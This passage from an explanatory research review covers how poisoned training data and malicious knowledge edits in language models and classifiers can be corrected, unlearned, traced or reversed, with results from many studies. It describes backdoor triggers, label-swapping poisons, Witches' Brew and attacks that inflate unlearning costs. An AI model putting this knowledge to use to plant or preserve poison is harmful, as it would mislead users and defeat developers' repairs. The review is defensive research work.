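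The models' answers in the game had become almost unrelated to the truth. They answered "true" to 50.1% of the questions for which that was correct and to 49.0% of the others. They had not gone back to the false capitals, which they chose on only 25 of 825 boards. On 696 boards, the models chose wrongly in the game even though all five versions of the direct question favoured the true capital. A developer who tested only direct questions would have considered these models repaired.

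Any further training might have caused the collapse, so Tian and Rizoiu also trained the poisoned and clean models further on text that did not mention the target countries. Relative to that training, correction lowered the poisoned models' accuracy by 67.3, 27.3 and 72.4 points more than it lowered the clean models'. Together with the other reported ranges, the 27.3-point figure implies that in one run the unrelated text alone lowered the poisoned model's accuracy by about 20 points or more. The poisoned models may therefore have been fragile enough for either kind of further training to damage them.

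Nobody has established why the addition study had the better result. The replacement study assigned false capitals in a cycle. For example, France might get Berlin, Germany might get Rome, and Italy might get Paris. The correction had to reassign every city at once, which could disturb a model more than correcting one isolated date. The two studies also differed in other ways, including the numerical precision of the scores, so the true statements in the addition study may not explain its better result. Tian and Rizoiu say they would like to vary these factors one at a time.

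The addition study is probably closer to the case of a poisoned encyclopedia entry. If someone changes the bridge's date in one article, other pages and older training data still give 1962. Correction restored all 165 direct answers within 512 updates, and 163 were still right at the end. The poison may not have caused the fall in game accuracy from 88.8% to 82.7%, because three of the six clean comparison conditions also finished below 80%.

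However, the corrected models in the addition study favoured the true capital less strongly than equally trained clean models did, with a median margin between 4.5 and 5.1, compared with 12.9 to 16.8. When Tian and Rizoiu told the models to use the false capital, the corrected models complied on 125 of 165 boards and the clean ones on 72. This suggests that a corrected model might take up the same falsehood more easily a second time, but nobody has tested this. It would matter if an attacker kept restoring the false text.

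The restored answers lasted through a little further training. In the small tests with Llama and Gemma, correction restored the true capital in all 12 sentences. After training on another 512,000 tokens that did not mention the target countries, neither model gave a false capital on any of 48 factual questions. The corrected Llama produced no valid decisions on 768 prompts in a separate task, but neither did a model trained only on true statements.

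The collapse to 10.8% comes from one model and one kind of fact, in three runs with 11 capitals each. Tian and Rizoiu had planned nine combinations of model and subject, including atomic numbers and postal abbreviations. In six, clean models could not play the game well enough to begin. In two of the other three, clean models lost too much of their skill during the later training to serve as controls. The contrast for Llama went in the opposite direction. The result is a good reason to test how a corrected model uses a fact, but it does not yet show that correction usually causes this kind of damage.

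### When the number fades and the story stays

A piece of misinformation can contain several errors, and an editor may correct only one of them. Tian and Rizoiu studied such a case using Facebook posts about the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. In January 2020, police in New South Wales said they had taken legal action, in some cases only a caution, against 183 people and had charged 24 over fires allegedly lit on purpose. The posts misreported this as more than 180 arrests for arson.

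Tian and Rizoiu trained small Qwen models on text that included 100 passages based on the false posts, on corrected versions of them, or on neutral text. The paper's main text and appendix name different versions of Qwen. They then asked the models for summaries, opinions and short briefings about the fires, mostly without mentioning arson. The models trained on the false posts claimed arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 of 36 for the corrected posts and 1 of 36 for the neutral text. Only 7 of the 15 answers gave the number 183, and others gave 13 or 133, so a search for 183 would have missed more than half of the false claims.

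In a second experiment, they varied the number and the wording separately, and collected 12 answers for each combination.

| Wording in the training passages | Number in the passages | Answers that claimed arson arrests | Answers that gave 183 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charges over fires allegedly lit on purpose | 24 | 0% | 0% |
| Charges over fires allegedly lit on purpose | 183 | 0% | 41.7% |
| Arrests for arson | 24 | 58.3% | 0% |
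| Arrests for arson | 183 | 66.7% | 41.7% |

The models learned the false story from the wording, whether or not the false number appeared with it. An editor who changed 183 to 24 but left "arrested for arson" would have corrected little besides the figure.

The false number also became less common in the answers, but the decisions based on it stayed wrong. A quarter of the way through training on the posts, 22 of 48 answers about the number of charges gave 183. By the end only 3 did, and most of the others had changed to 133. Tian and Rizoiu checked each answer against thresholds of 50 and 100 charges, both above the true figure of 24. Wrong decisions rose from 78 to 86 out of 96, because 133 is also above both thresholds.

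All this happened during a single training run on the false posts, so it shows how a number can drift while keeping its general size, but not how a model responds to a correction. The false posts explain only part of the errors, because models trained on neutral text also often gave 133. Those models ended with 68 wrong decisions, compared with 48 after training on the corrected posts. None of the models gave 24 at the end.

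Correct information in the prompt helped where training had not. When Tian and Rizoiu added the police's distinction between charges and other legal action to the question, the claim of arson arrests disappeared from all 12 answers by models trained on the false posts. In a pilot test with one corrected capital model, stating the true capital in the prompt raised its score in the game from 43 to 55 out of 55, while an irrelevant fact raised it only to 44. A retrieval system could therefore hide some of the remaining damage if it finds the right passage, but it would not change the weights.

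### Corrections that repeat the false claim

Tian and Rizoiu's correction simply stated the true capitals. Many corrections on the web, such as fact-checks and retraction notices, instead repeat a false claim to deny it. *Negation Neglect* (Mayne, McKinney and colleagues, 2026) reports that fine-tuning a model on documents that flag a claim as false can lead the model to treat the claim as true.

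Something similar may happen with retracted scientific papers, which often stay online with a notice at the top. In a LessWrong discussion of *Negation Neglect*, a member of the research team described rough early tests. In some cases, a model gave a retracted paper's conclusions when asked about the subject, but correctly said the paper had been retracted when asked about the paper itself. The team found such cases hard to interpret, partly because the training data might also include the paper from before its retraction.

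An ordinary revert on Wikipedia avoids this problem because it replaces the false date with the true one. A sentence such as "the bridge did not open in 1926, as some sources claim" might correct a model less well than a plain statement that the bridge opened in 1962.

### Real edits and successive snapshots

All these experiments used text that researchers wrote or selected for the purpose. Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck (2026), in *Small edits, large models*, worked with real Wikipedia edits by a group of volunteers who add sourced material on animal welfare. The group had made 125 edits to 115 pages. After Llama-3.2-1B trained on text from these edits, its perplexity fell from 11.9 to 8.4 on animal-welfare text and rose slightly, from 15.5 to 16.1, on other Wikipedia text. The edits with the most consistent influence gave specific commitments, organisations and years.

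Brazilek and colleagues conclude that a small editing campaign measurably shapes how language models handle a topic, but their experiment supports a weaker claim. The edits made up all of the training text, whereas a real update would mix them with billions of other words. The abstract describes the test text as held out, but the methods section describes testing each model on the same two sets of text used for training. The researchers measured how well the models predicted text, not what the models told users. The edits were also accurate, and the study did not include reverting them.

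No experiment yet appears to follow a poisoned entry through a revert and the next update. *When to Review* comes close in method because it trains on changes between Wikipedia snapshots, but it does not describe any poisoned or reverted entries. A direct test would need three models: one trained on the poisoned snapshot and then the repaired one, one trained on the poisoned snapshot and then a later one that still contains the poison, and a control never trained on the poison. It would also need doses as small as a single article, because each false fact in the capital experiments appeared hundreds of times or more.

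## Experiments on removing the poisoned entries by retraining or unlearning

A true statement in a later update competes with a falsehood that the model has already learned. Removal is instead meant to produce the model the developer would have had without the poisoned entry in the training data. A developer with complete records can do this exactly, but every update since the poisoning adds to the work required. Faster methods only approximate the result, and most methods, exact or approximate, fail when much of the poison has not been found.

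### Restoring a checkpoint and rerunning the updates

Suppose a developer updates a model every month, trains it on the false bridge date in update 14, and finds out after update 23. Exact recovery then takes four steps:

1. Restore the checkpoint (saved state of the model) from just before update 14.
2. Delete the false entry and all its copies from the stored training data for updates 14 to 23.
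3. Run those ten updates again in order.
4. Repeat the post-training that turns the result into a chatbot.

The developer also has to delete the poisoned entry from the later updates, because replay may have reintroduced it. Rerunning the updates keeps the true facts the model learned in updates 15 to 23, which the developer would lose by going back to the old checkpoint.

If each update uses 10 billion tokens, the rerun uses 100 billion. Retraining from scratch would take about 22 times as many tokens, assuming an original training run of 2 trillion tokens plus the 23 updates. If the developer had found the entry straight after update 14, a rerun of 10 billion tokens would have been enough. Each month of delay adds one more update to the rerun.

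The checkpoints need fairly little storage. AdamW keeps two running averages for every weight, and the rerun needs these as well as the weights. At four bytes per number, a checkpoint of a 7-billion-parameter model takes up 84 gigabytes, so one from before each of the 23 updates would take about 1.9 terabytes. A developer who saved a checkpoint only after every fifth update would have to restart from the one after update 10 and rerun 13 updates instead of 10.

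The training data are harder to keep. The developer needs the exact text of every update, its order, the learning rates, the random seeds and the version of the software. A list of web addresses is not enough, because the pages change. Replacing the deleted entry with clean text of the same length also helps, because it keeps every other document in its original batch. Banaei and colleagues swapped documents in OLMo 2's training in much the same way.

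Old training text can also contain personal data. Newatia, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* that the total risk of a breach grows the longer an organisation stores such data. A developer may therefore have good reasons to delete the records that an exact rerun would need.

### Shortcuts for a developer who has found all the poison

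Some methods store more during training so that removing poisoned data later takes less computation. FedRecover (Cao and colleagues, 2022) is an early example for federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model on their own data and send a server only their changes to the weights. The server keeps a record of past models and changes. If it detects malicious participants, it repeats the training without them, but it estimates most of the honest participants' changes from the record and only occasionally requests exact ones. It cannot just add up the honest participants' old changes, because they calculated them on a poisoned model.

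A developer who trains on a web crawl could similarly store the change each training step makes to the model, then later subtract the changes from steps that included poisoned data. *MUBox* (Li, Thuraisingham and Wei, 2025) compared this method, called Amnesiac, with other ways of making an image classifier forget 1,000 of its 50,000 training images. These images were not poisoned, but the test shows the drawbacks of each method.

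| Method | Time, compared with retraining | Extra storage | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain without the images | 1 | none | 93.0% |
| Subtract the stored steps (Amnesiac) | 0.39 | 428 GB | 69.0% |
| Retrain only the affected parts (SISA) | 0.97 | 0.2 GB | 83.8% |
| Push the model away from its old answers, then restore its other abilities (SCRUB) | 0.03 | none | 92.9% |
| Shrink selected weights (SSD) | 0.008 | none | 82.4% |
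| Choose weights to change for each image (L-CODEC) | 8.2 | none | 77.9% |

Amnesiac needed 428 gigabytes of storage for a classifier with about 11 million weights. For a model with 7 billion weights, each stored step would take 28 gigabytes, and 10,000 steps would take 280 terabytes. The method also damaged the model a lot, because each step it subtracted also included what the model had learned from clean images.

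SISA divides the data into parts, trains a separate model on each and combines their answers, so deleting an entry requires retraining only one model. This test used five parts, and a thousand images scattered at random will fall in all of them, so SISA avoids almost no retraining. The same would be true of poisoned documents scattered through a crawl, but not of a single false date. The drawback is that each model trains on less data. Before any deletions, the combined classifier was 83.8% accurate, compared with 93.2% for the ordinary one.

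*MUBox* also describes tests on poisoned classifiers in which each method received a complete list of the poisoned images. In the first test, 5,000 training images had a small patch in the corner and a false label. Most methods removed this backdoor, but five failed, and one of those five left the classifier giving the attacker's label to every image. After full retraining, the classifier gave the attacker's label to about 10% of test images with the patch. A tenth of the test images really belonged to that class, so the rate would not fall to zero even when retraining worked.

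The results were less consistent when the poisoned images had swapped labels. Several methods restored the classifier's accuracy on new images, but it still gave the poisoned images their false labels. Other methods made it forget the false labels but lowered its general accuracy. A method that favours weights of zero did not make the classifier forget the false labels with 2,500 poisoned images, but with 5,000 it achieved the best balance between forgetting them and keeping general accuracy. All the methods used the settings from their original papers, so better tuning might have helped some of them.

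*Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024) reports more pessimistic findings. The unlearning methods tested on image classifiers and language models failed to remove the effects of poisoning, even with a fairly large computing budget. The poisoning included attacks that lower a model's general accuracy, attacks on chosen inputs, and a test poison made of random noise. Pawelczyk and colleagues concluded that the methods currently offer little advantage over retraining.

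One of the hardest cases was Witches' Brew, an attack that makes faint changes to training images but keeps their correct labels. *Δ-Influence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports that Pawelczyk and colleagues could remove its effect only by retraining without any of the poisoned images, although the other methods also had the full list of them. Most methods could remove the effect of the patch in the *MUBox* test, perhaps because the patch is a much cruder signal. A method that removes one kind of poison may therefore fail to remove another.

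### Retraining on the poison that nobody found

A developer will rarely have a complete list of the poisoned entries. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, study what happens when the developer has found only some of them. Most earlier research on unlearning was about privacy, where a user asks for certain data to be deleted and the developer knows exactly which. Retraining without those data is then the ideal that faster methods are designed to approximate. With poisoning, the remaining data can still contain poisoned entries, and retraining on them teaches the model the same behaviour again.

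Suppose an attacker has planted 1,000 documents and the developer finds 70% of them. The other 300 are still more than the 250 that were enough for a simple backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments, so deleting the 700 and retraining from scratch might not remove the backdoor. If the developer finds 80%, the remaining 200 fall between the 100 documents that failed in those experiments and the 250 that worked.

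Goel and colleagues poisoned image classifiers by adding a small pattern of white pixels to 500 of 50,000 training images and giving those images a false label. To simulate finding only some of the poisoned images, they removed a random 10% of them, then 20%, and so on, retraining each time. Accuracy on images with the pattern did not improve until they had removed at least 80% of the poisoned images, when about 100 remained. They report similar trends with only 100 poisoned images (0.2% of the training data), where removing 80% would leave 20. This suggests that developers cannot treat any single number of remaining poisoned items as safe.

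Removal worked more gradually in their other test, in which half the cat pictures had the label "dog" and half the dog pictures had the label "cat". The more of the false labels they removed before retraining, the better the classifier became at telling cats from dogs. The clean pictures contradicted these false labels but not the white pixels.

A false fact probably behaves more like the swapped labels. In the experiment by Churina and colleagues, models gave far fewer false answers when a tenth of the passages were false than when half were. If a dataset had 460 true and 460 false passages about a fact, deleting 90% of the false ones would leave 46 out of 506, or about 9%. If the same relationship held, retraining would remove most of the false answers despite the remaining false passages. Deleting the entries found by an incomplete search may therefore be well worthwhile for a false date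 but nearly useless for a backdoor.

Poisoned text can be easier to trace than poisoned images, because a developer who has found one document with a fixed trigger phrase can search the whole dataset for that phrase and may find all the others. A search for a false claim would find exact copies but miss rewordings. Such a search would not produce the random sample of poison that Goel and colleagues assume the developer has found. They also note that learning theory suggests finding the rest from a small sample may be impossible when the poison is hard to detect.

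### Removing a backdoor with only a sample of the poison

One method that Goel and colleagues tested did remove the white-pixel backdoor after they had identified just 10% of the poisoned images. It is called Selective Synaptic Dampening, or SSD, and it involves no further training, so the undiscovered images cannot teach the model the backdoor again. It estimates how important each weight is for the known poison (*P*) and for the training data as a whole (*A*). If *P* is more than α times *A*, the method changes the weight:

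new weight = old weight × min(λ*A*/*P*, 1)

α determines which weights change, and λ determines how much they shrink. With invented values of α = 10 and λ = 1, a weight with *P* = 50 and *A* = 1 would shrink to a fiftieth of its size, and one with *P* = 3 and *A* = 1 would stay the same. *A* includes the undiscovered poison, but there is too little of it in the data to affect the average much.

SSD lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 8.9 percentage points on one dataset and 3.3 on the other. It also did not undo the effect of the swapped cat and dog labels. Goel and colleagues think this is because a backdoor depends heavily on a few weights, while the confusion between two classes is spread over many. The ratio of *P* to *A* reached about 800 in a few weights for the backdoor, but never reached 200 for the swapped labels. A false fact stored in weights that the model also uses for ordinary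 language might be equally hard to remove this way, though this test did not cover language models.

Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup (2024), in *Potion*, tried to reduce the damage by changing how SSD estimates importance, so that a few extreme estimates would have less effect, and by adding an automatic search for settings. The search uses changes in the model's answers on the known poison to estimate how much of the unknown poison has gone. The table gives averages over two datasets with 100, 500 or 1,000 poisoned images, of which the developer had found between one and all.

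| Method | Share of poison healed | Loss of ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining without the known poison | 40.7% | not given |
| SSD | 83.4% | 5.7 points |
| Potion | 93.7% | 1.4 points |

A model counts as "healed" if it correctly labels an image with the trigger, which is a stricter test than no longer giving the attacker's label. The averages don't show how much the results depend on the share of poisoned entries found. Retraining was the best method in Goel and colleagues' tests when the list of poisoned entries was complete, but it does badly on average because most of the cases involve incomplete lists.

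RELOAD, a newer method from Newatia and colleagues, was designed for developers who have already deleted the data they want the model to forget. Before deleting anything, the developer saves the gradient (the direction and size of the change that training would make to each weight) for the whole dataset. Subtracting the gradient for the remaining data gives the gradient for the deleted data. RELOAD takes one step to undo the deleted data's influence, resets the weights most closely tied to that data, and then trains the model on the remaining data.

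In one test, RELOAD restored high accuracy on the affected images after the developer had identified only ten of 100 poisoned images. This is surprising because its last stage trains on data that still contain the other 90, and Schoepf and colleagues blame this kind of training for the failure of other methods. On a second dataset, a method called Bad Teacher did better than RELOAD but took much longer. Bad Teacher had done poorly in all of Goel and colleagues' tests, so results in this field seem to depend a good deal on the amount of poison and on how researchers implement each method.

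### Tracing the poison from a wrong answer

All these methods require the developer to have found some poisoned training data, but often the first sign of poisoning will be a wrong answer. Li and colleagues' Δ-Influence method starts from a single wrong answer and searches the training data for its cause.

Li and colleagues' method builds on influence functions, which estimate how much each training example contributed to a particular answer. On their own, these estimates are too noisy to identify poison reliably. The method therefore alters the test image, for example by blurring or rotating it, pairs it with a random label, and recalculates the estimates. A poisoned training image's influence score usually drops sharply, because the alteration breaks its connection with the wrong answer. In an invented example, a poisoned image's score might drop from 40 to 2, while a clean image's might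 go from 40 to 38 or 43. The method flags images whose scores fall sharply under nearly all the alterations.

Li and colleagues tested the detection method with three attacks on each of two datasets. After they retrained without the flagged images, the attack success rate was below 5% in all six cases. With the best of the other detection methods, it was below 5% in three. Only 2–37% of the flagged images were poisoned, but the retrained classifiers lost little accuracy. Training the existing classifiers further on the remaining images removed the poison about as well as retraining from scratch. SSD and SCRUB also removed it, but they did more damage because so many of the flagged images were clean.

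The share of the poison that a developer must find varied greatly between attacks. An attack that spread a faint pattern over the whole image kept working unless nearly all the poisoned images were removed. For Witches' Brew on one dataset, removing the flagged 19% of the poison reduced the success rate to zero, while removing the other 81% left it at 100%. Li and colleagues conclude that a few of the images caused almost all of the attack's effect. But the comparison is not quite even. At the reported precision of 3.3%, the first removal took out roughly 2,900 images, nearly all of them clean, and the second took out about 400, all poisoned. Some of those clean images may also have contributed to the attack's success.

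Searching for the poison from a known poisoned training image was less reliable than searching from a wrong answer. For Witches' Brew, it found 84% of the poison on one dataset, and removing that was enough to stop the attack. On the other dataset it found only 8%, and the attack still worked every time. This matters for update feeds because a Wikipedia revert identifies a bad training document, not a bad answer. The developer could instead ask the model when the bridge opened and, if it gives 1926, trace that answer. This would require a text version of the method and influence estimates for billions of documents, whereas the main tests used 50,000 images.

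### What carries over to language models

Most of this evidence comes from classifiers that choose from a fixed list of labels, and some repairs are easier for them than for models that generate text. Goel and colleagues found that SCRUB, which had done poorly against their other backdoors, worked well on medical images with only two possible labels. If a model must choose between "tumour" and "no tumour", training it not to give the wrong answer leaves only the right one. Training a language model not to say that the bridge opened in 1926 does not teach it that the right year is 1962. Unless the remaining training data include the true date, a successful removal may leave the model with no answer.

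Newatia and colleagues tried RELOAD on language models that had learned facts about invented authors. When they removed the facts about 1% of the authors, a statistical test could not distinguish the result from a model that had never trained on those facts, and performance on other questions improved slightly. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, this took eight minutes on a single processor and changed 7% of the weights. For 5% or 10% of the authors, RELOAD removed the facts but did not restore the model's other abilities. Newatia and colleagues suspect they used too few examples for the repair.

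The invented authors resemble false facts from a poisoned article, but the test was easier than a real recovery because the researchers knew all the facts they wanted to remove and there was no true version for the model to return to. A developer should also test whether the model can use the true fact in a decision, as with the corrected models in Tian and Rizoiu's capital experiments.

### Attacks on the cost of removal

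An attacker can also increase the computation needed for removal. Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld (2022), in *Hard to Forget*, attacked a method with a formal guarantee that its result is statistically almost indistinguishable from a retrained model. For each deletion, the method makes a quick approximate correction to the weights and adds an upper limit on the resulting error to a running total. Once the total passes a threshold, the guarantee no longer holds, so the method retrains the model from scratch and resets the total.

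The attacker contributes training data with small alterations that make each of these corrections less accurate, and then asks for the data to be deleted. The total error reaches the threshold sooner, so the developer has to retrain more often. In one test on handwritten digits, the number of quick deletions between retrainings fell from 132 to about 8. At that rate, 1,000 deletions require roughly 109 retrainings instead of 7 or 8. In tests on four datasets, the number of quick deletions between retrainings fell by 67–94%.

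The attack did not lower the model's accuracy in the digit test, so an ordinary evaluation would not have revealed it. It worked about as well when the attacker had only similar data instead of the developer's own. Marchant and colleagues discuss several defences. Making the model less sensitive to individual examples tends to reduce its accuracy. Filtering out examples with unusually large influence would also discard some clean ones. Unlearning methods with a fixed running time cannot be slowed down, but they might fail to remove the data properly.

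These experiments used simple linear models, and no comparable guarantee was available for deep networks. But restoring a checkpoint and rerunning later updates is vulnerable to a cruder version of the same attack. Someone could add false entries to an encyclopedia without caring whether editors revert them. If a developer had promised to remove every reverted entry exactly, an entry discovered ten updates late would force the developer to rerun ten updates. The developer could limit the computation by collecting the discoveries and rerunning the updates once every three months, but some of the poison would then stay in the model for up to three months after its discovery.

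## Experiments on reversing direct edits to a model's weights

A poisoned entry can also reach a model without training on text. If a developer turns every changed fact in a Wikidata feed into a knowledge edit, and a vandal changes the bridge's date from 1962 to 1926, that change becomes an edit too. Editing methods don't check whether a new fact is true. An edit is designed to change the model's answer from one example, unlike a single sentence in a web crawl.

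### What an edit adds to the weights

ROME, a widely used editing method, changes one matrix *W* in a middle layer of the network. It finds the pattern of activity that the subject's name produces there, works out what output would lead the model to the new answer, and adds the product of two vectors:

new *W* = *W* + *uv*ᵀ

For an input *x*, the layer's output then changes by *u* times the number *v*ᵀ*x*. The method sets *v* so that this number is large for the edited subject and small for most others. With invented values, the number might be 1 for the bridge, 0.2 for a tower in the same town and 0 for a frog, so the edit would shift the output by *u* for the bridge, by a fifth of *u* for the tower and not at all for the frog.

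A developer who stored the two vectors can subtract their product from the edited matrix to recover the original, apart from tiny rounding errors. The vectors take up much less space than a copy of the matrix. In GPT2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 2019, they have 8,000 entries in total, compared with about 10 million in the matrix.

### When later edits build on the poisoned one

Subtracting a poisoned edit no longer exactly undoes its effects if the developer has made other edits since, because the method calculates each edit from the current weights. Consider a simplified version of ROME that treats each output as a single number. Suppose a poisoned edit about a bridge shifts the bridge's output by 10. A tower overlaps with the bridge by 0.2, so its output shifts by 2. A later, true edit about the tower needs a total shift of 5, so it adds only 3. Subtracting the poisoned edit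 then leaves the tower's output 2 short of the correct value.

If the developer now subtracts the poisoned edit, the tower is left with a shift of 3 instead of 5, and the true edit may stop working. The bridge is also slightly off, because the tower's edit shifts its output by 0.2 × 3, or 0.6, instead of the 0.2 × 5, or 1, it would have been without the poison. In general, if the poisoned edit has size *r* and the overlap is *c*, subtraction leaves an error of −*cr* in the later fact and −*c*²*r* in the poisoned one, so the errors disappear only if the facts do not overlap.

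The exact repair is to restore the matrix from before the poisoned edit and recalculate the later edits in order. This is the same as restoring a checkpoint and rerunning the updates, except that each step processes one fact instead of billions of tokens.

### Editing a fact and editing it back

A developer who simply follows the feed would instead make a second edit on top of the first, because a Wikidata editor's revert to 1962 arrives as another changed fact. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *WilKE*, used this kind of rollback to measure the side effects of editing, which they call toxicity. They defined toxicity as the difference in the weights that remains after an edit to a new answer and a second edit back to the old one, a difference that would be zero if a model worked like a database.

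Side effects accumulated over 1,024 edits with ROME to GPT2-XL and GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. The overall size of the weights in the edited layer grew to hundreds of times its original value, and the models performed much worse. Editing a few facts, such as changing the maker of the iPhone from Apple to Boeing, caused sudden jumps in the size of the weights, even when each edit was made alone. Hu and colleagues found these facts partly by looking for cases where the first edit worked but the edit back succeeded less than 10% of the time. After they removed these facts, the side effects were much smaller but still built up steadily.

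They blamed ROME's practice of editing the same layer for every fact, and designed WilKE to choose a layer for each one. In the same test of 1,024 edits, WilKE's success rate for new edits was about 71% on both models, compared with 16% and 29% for ROME, but it scored below 20% on keeping earlier edits. A revert passed on as a second edit may therefore restore the right date but leave the weights altered. An edit war at the source would presumably add to the damage each time the date changed, regardless of which date was finally kept.

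### Reversing an edit without any record of it

Someone who downloads an edited model from a stranger has no stored vectors and no earlier matrix. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, developed a method for this situation that uses only the edited weights. It relies on singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of simple terms, from strongest to weakest:

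*W* = σ₁*u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + σ₂*u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + σ₃*u*₃*v*₃ᵀ + …

Each term is a product of two vectors, like a ROME edit, and σ is the term's strength. ROME has to make the new answer very prominent, so the edit tends to be in the strongest terms. Youssef and colleagues delete the first *k* terms, which requires no training and no knowledge of the edited fact.

They tested this on 310 ROME edits from CounterFact, a standard set of facts with false alternatives, and made each edit in an otherwise unedited model. They counted a reversal as successful if the model's next token after the prompt matched the original model's. The table gives the best result for each model.

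| Model | Terms deleted | Original token restored | Edited answer still given |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 11 | 94.5% | 1.3% |
| GPT-J | 14 | 80.0% | 2.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 15 | 80.0% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13 | 62.9% | 26.1% |

The paper's headline figure of 94% is therefore for the oldest and smallest of the four models. In GPT2-XL, the strongest term nearly matched the edit (similarity 0.98), and deleting it alone restored 87% of the answers. In Llama 3, the similarity was only 0.20, and deleting one term restored 5%.

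Choosing *k* could also be a problem, since Youssef and colleagues found the best value by comparing the results with the original model's answers, which a real defender wouldn't have. The choice hardly matters for GPT2-XL edited with ROME, where any value from 10 to 15 restored at least 93% of the answers. But with MEND, a method that trains a second network to calculate the edits, deleting one term from GPT2-XL's edited matrices restored 74% of the answers and deleting three restored only 20%.

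Edits made with other methods are better hidden. MEMIT spreads each edit over several layers, and the best reversal results for single edits were 55% on Qwen2.5 and 75% on Mistral-7B. AlphaEdit keeps its changes away from directions that matter for the model's other knowledge, which makes the edit stand out less. Reversing AlphaEdit's changes in Llama 3 required deleting 2,162 terms, more than half of those in each edited matrix, and restored 64% of the answers. Llama 3 did about as well on six general language tests after reversal as before it, but the reversal in those tests deleted only 15 terms from one matrix. The tests also compared the reversed models with edited ones rather than the original, so they could have missed damage from the edit itself.

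Youssef and colleagues also tried to identify the answer an edit had planted. They used 600 matrices with known edits to train part of each model to produce the new answer from an edited matrix. This method gave the correct answer for 91–99% of new ROME edits but less than 3% of AlphaEdit edits. They made the training matrices by editing the original model, and a defender who has that model can simply subtract its matrix from the edited one to isolate the change. The answer alone would also not identify the edited fact, since a developer who recovered "1926" would still not know what was supposed to have happened that year.

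### Reversing some edits and keeping others

Deleting the strongest terms removes true updates along with false ones. In *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to reverse only chosen edits. Their method needs the edited model and a list of the subjects and relations to reverse, such as "the bridge, opening year", but not the original answers or a list of the edits to keep.

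The method takes the strongest 256 or 512 terms and changes individual entries within them instead of deleting whole terms. In a term σ*uv*ᵀ, it multiplies each entry of *u* by its own gate *g*, a number between 0 and 1, and then rescales the vector to its old length:

new *u*ᵢ = *s* × *g*ᵢ × *u*ᵢ

Here *s* is the rescaling factor. The method does the same with *v*, multiplies the new vectors together and adds back the weaker terms unchanged. For example, if *u* = (0.6, 0.8) and the gates are 1 and 0.1, the vector becomes (0.6, 0.08) and, after rescaling, about (0.99, 0.13). If the edit depended mainly on the second entry, this would remove most of the edit from the term.

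The method trains the gates until the model's next-token probabilities for the listed facts are similar to those of the same model with all the strong terms deleted. A penalty discourages changes at any word of the prompt except the end of the subject's name. Jiang and colleagues assume that different edits depend on different entries, so that shrinking the entries for one fact leaves the others mostly intact.

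The researchers made 100 edits to a model and then reversed 50 of them at once. The table shows how often the resulting model's next token matched the original model's for the reversed facts and the edited model's for the facts to be kept. The test prompts were rewordings of the ones used for editing.

| Editing method and model | Reversed facts, before | Reversed facts, after | Kept edits, after |
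|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT2-XL | 21% | 96% | 74% |
| ROME, Llama 3 8B | 28% | 76% | 84% |
| MEMIT, GPT2-XL | 47% | 82% | 84% |
| MEMIT, Llama 3 8B | 21% | 59% | 55% |
| AlphaEdit, GPT2-XL | 33% | 84% | 84% |
| AlphaEdit, Llama 3 8B | 26% | 50% | 57% |

Deleting all the strong terms would have preserved only 21–48% of the kept edits in these six cases. Selective reversal is clearly better, but on Llama 3 it changed the next token for more than 40% of the MEMIT and AlphaEdit edits it was supposed to keep. Reversing one fact at a time usually did less harm. With ROME on Llama 2, for example, it left 93% of the kept edits unchanged, compared with 75% when reversing 50 facts together.

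The reversal was less effective on the exact prompts used to make the edits. For ROME edits, the next token matched the unedited model's in 59% of cases on GPT2-XL and 46% on Llama 3, up from zero before the reversal.

Jiang and colleagues also tried a simpler repair, using AlphaEdit to edit the 50 facts back towards the answers of the model without the strong terms. On the CounterFact edits in the table, this restored about as many answers in most cases and kept more of the other edits, although on a second dataset it often kept fewer. The method used for the second edit mattered. Using MEMIT to undo MEMIT edits in Llama 3 lowered the share of original answers from 21% to 10%. A developer who reverts changes with the same editing method that made them should therefore check that the reverts work.

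With 1,000 edits in the model, selective reversal became much less reliable. On GPT2-XL with AlphaEdit, it restored 80% of 50 chosen facts and preserved 76% of the rest. On Llama 3 with MEMIT, it restored 30% and preserved 28%. Jiang and colleagues think the entries for different edits overlap more as edits accumulate. They left ROME out of this test because it performs poorly after so many edits. They tested no number of edits between 100 and 1,000, so it is unknown when the method stops being useful, which probably depends on the model and editing method. A feed that sends every changed fact to the model could pass 1,000 edits quickly.

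The study assumes that somebody has already found the edits to reverse. Finding them is easier with a feed than with a model from a stranger, because a revert on Wikidata names the subject and the property that changed. But a developer who still has the log of edits may also have the saved weights, and could then restore and recalculate them exactly.

### What a complete reversal would have to show

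The two reversal studies mostly test the next token after a prompt about the edited fact, which can make a reversal look better than it is. In one example from Youssef and colleagues, the original Llama 3 continued "Concha Espina passed away at" with "the age of 70", and the reversed model continued it with "the age of 88". This counts as a success because the next token is "the" in both cases.

Jiang and colleagues defend the measure by arguing that the first token largely determines the rest of the answer. To test this, they made edited models start with the original model's first token and compared up to ten of the tokens that followed with the original model's continuation. Of these, 37–57% matched. Some differences may be harmless changes in wording, but the result is weak support for judging a repair by one token.

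Neither study tests whether a reversal also corrects answers that depend on the edited fact. After a reversal, a model might give 1962 as the year the bridge opened and still say that the bridge is older than one from 1940. Tian and Rizoiu's capital experiments showed that a test of direct answers can miss this kind of failure. General language tests would not reveal it either, because they rarely involve the edited fact.

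A repaired model should be compared with one that received every edit except the poisoned one. Youssef and colleagues had this control for their single edits, because it is the original model. Jiang and colleagues reversed 50 edits and kept 50. They compared the reversed facts with the original model and the kept edits with the fully edited model, but neither model contains only the 50 kept edits. If the repaired weights are identical to the control's, as they should be after an exact restoration and recalculation, the reversal is complete and no further test is needed.

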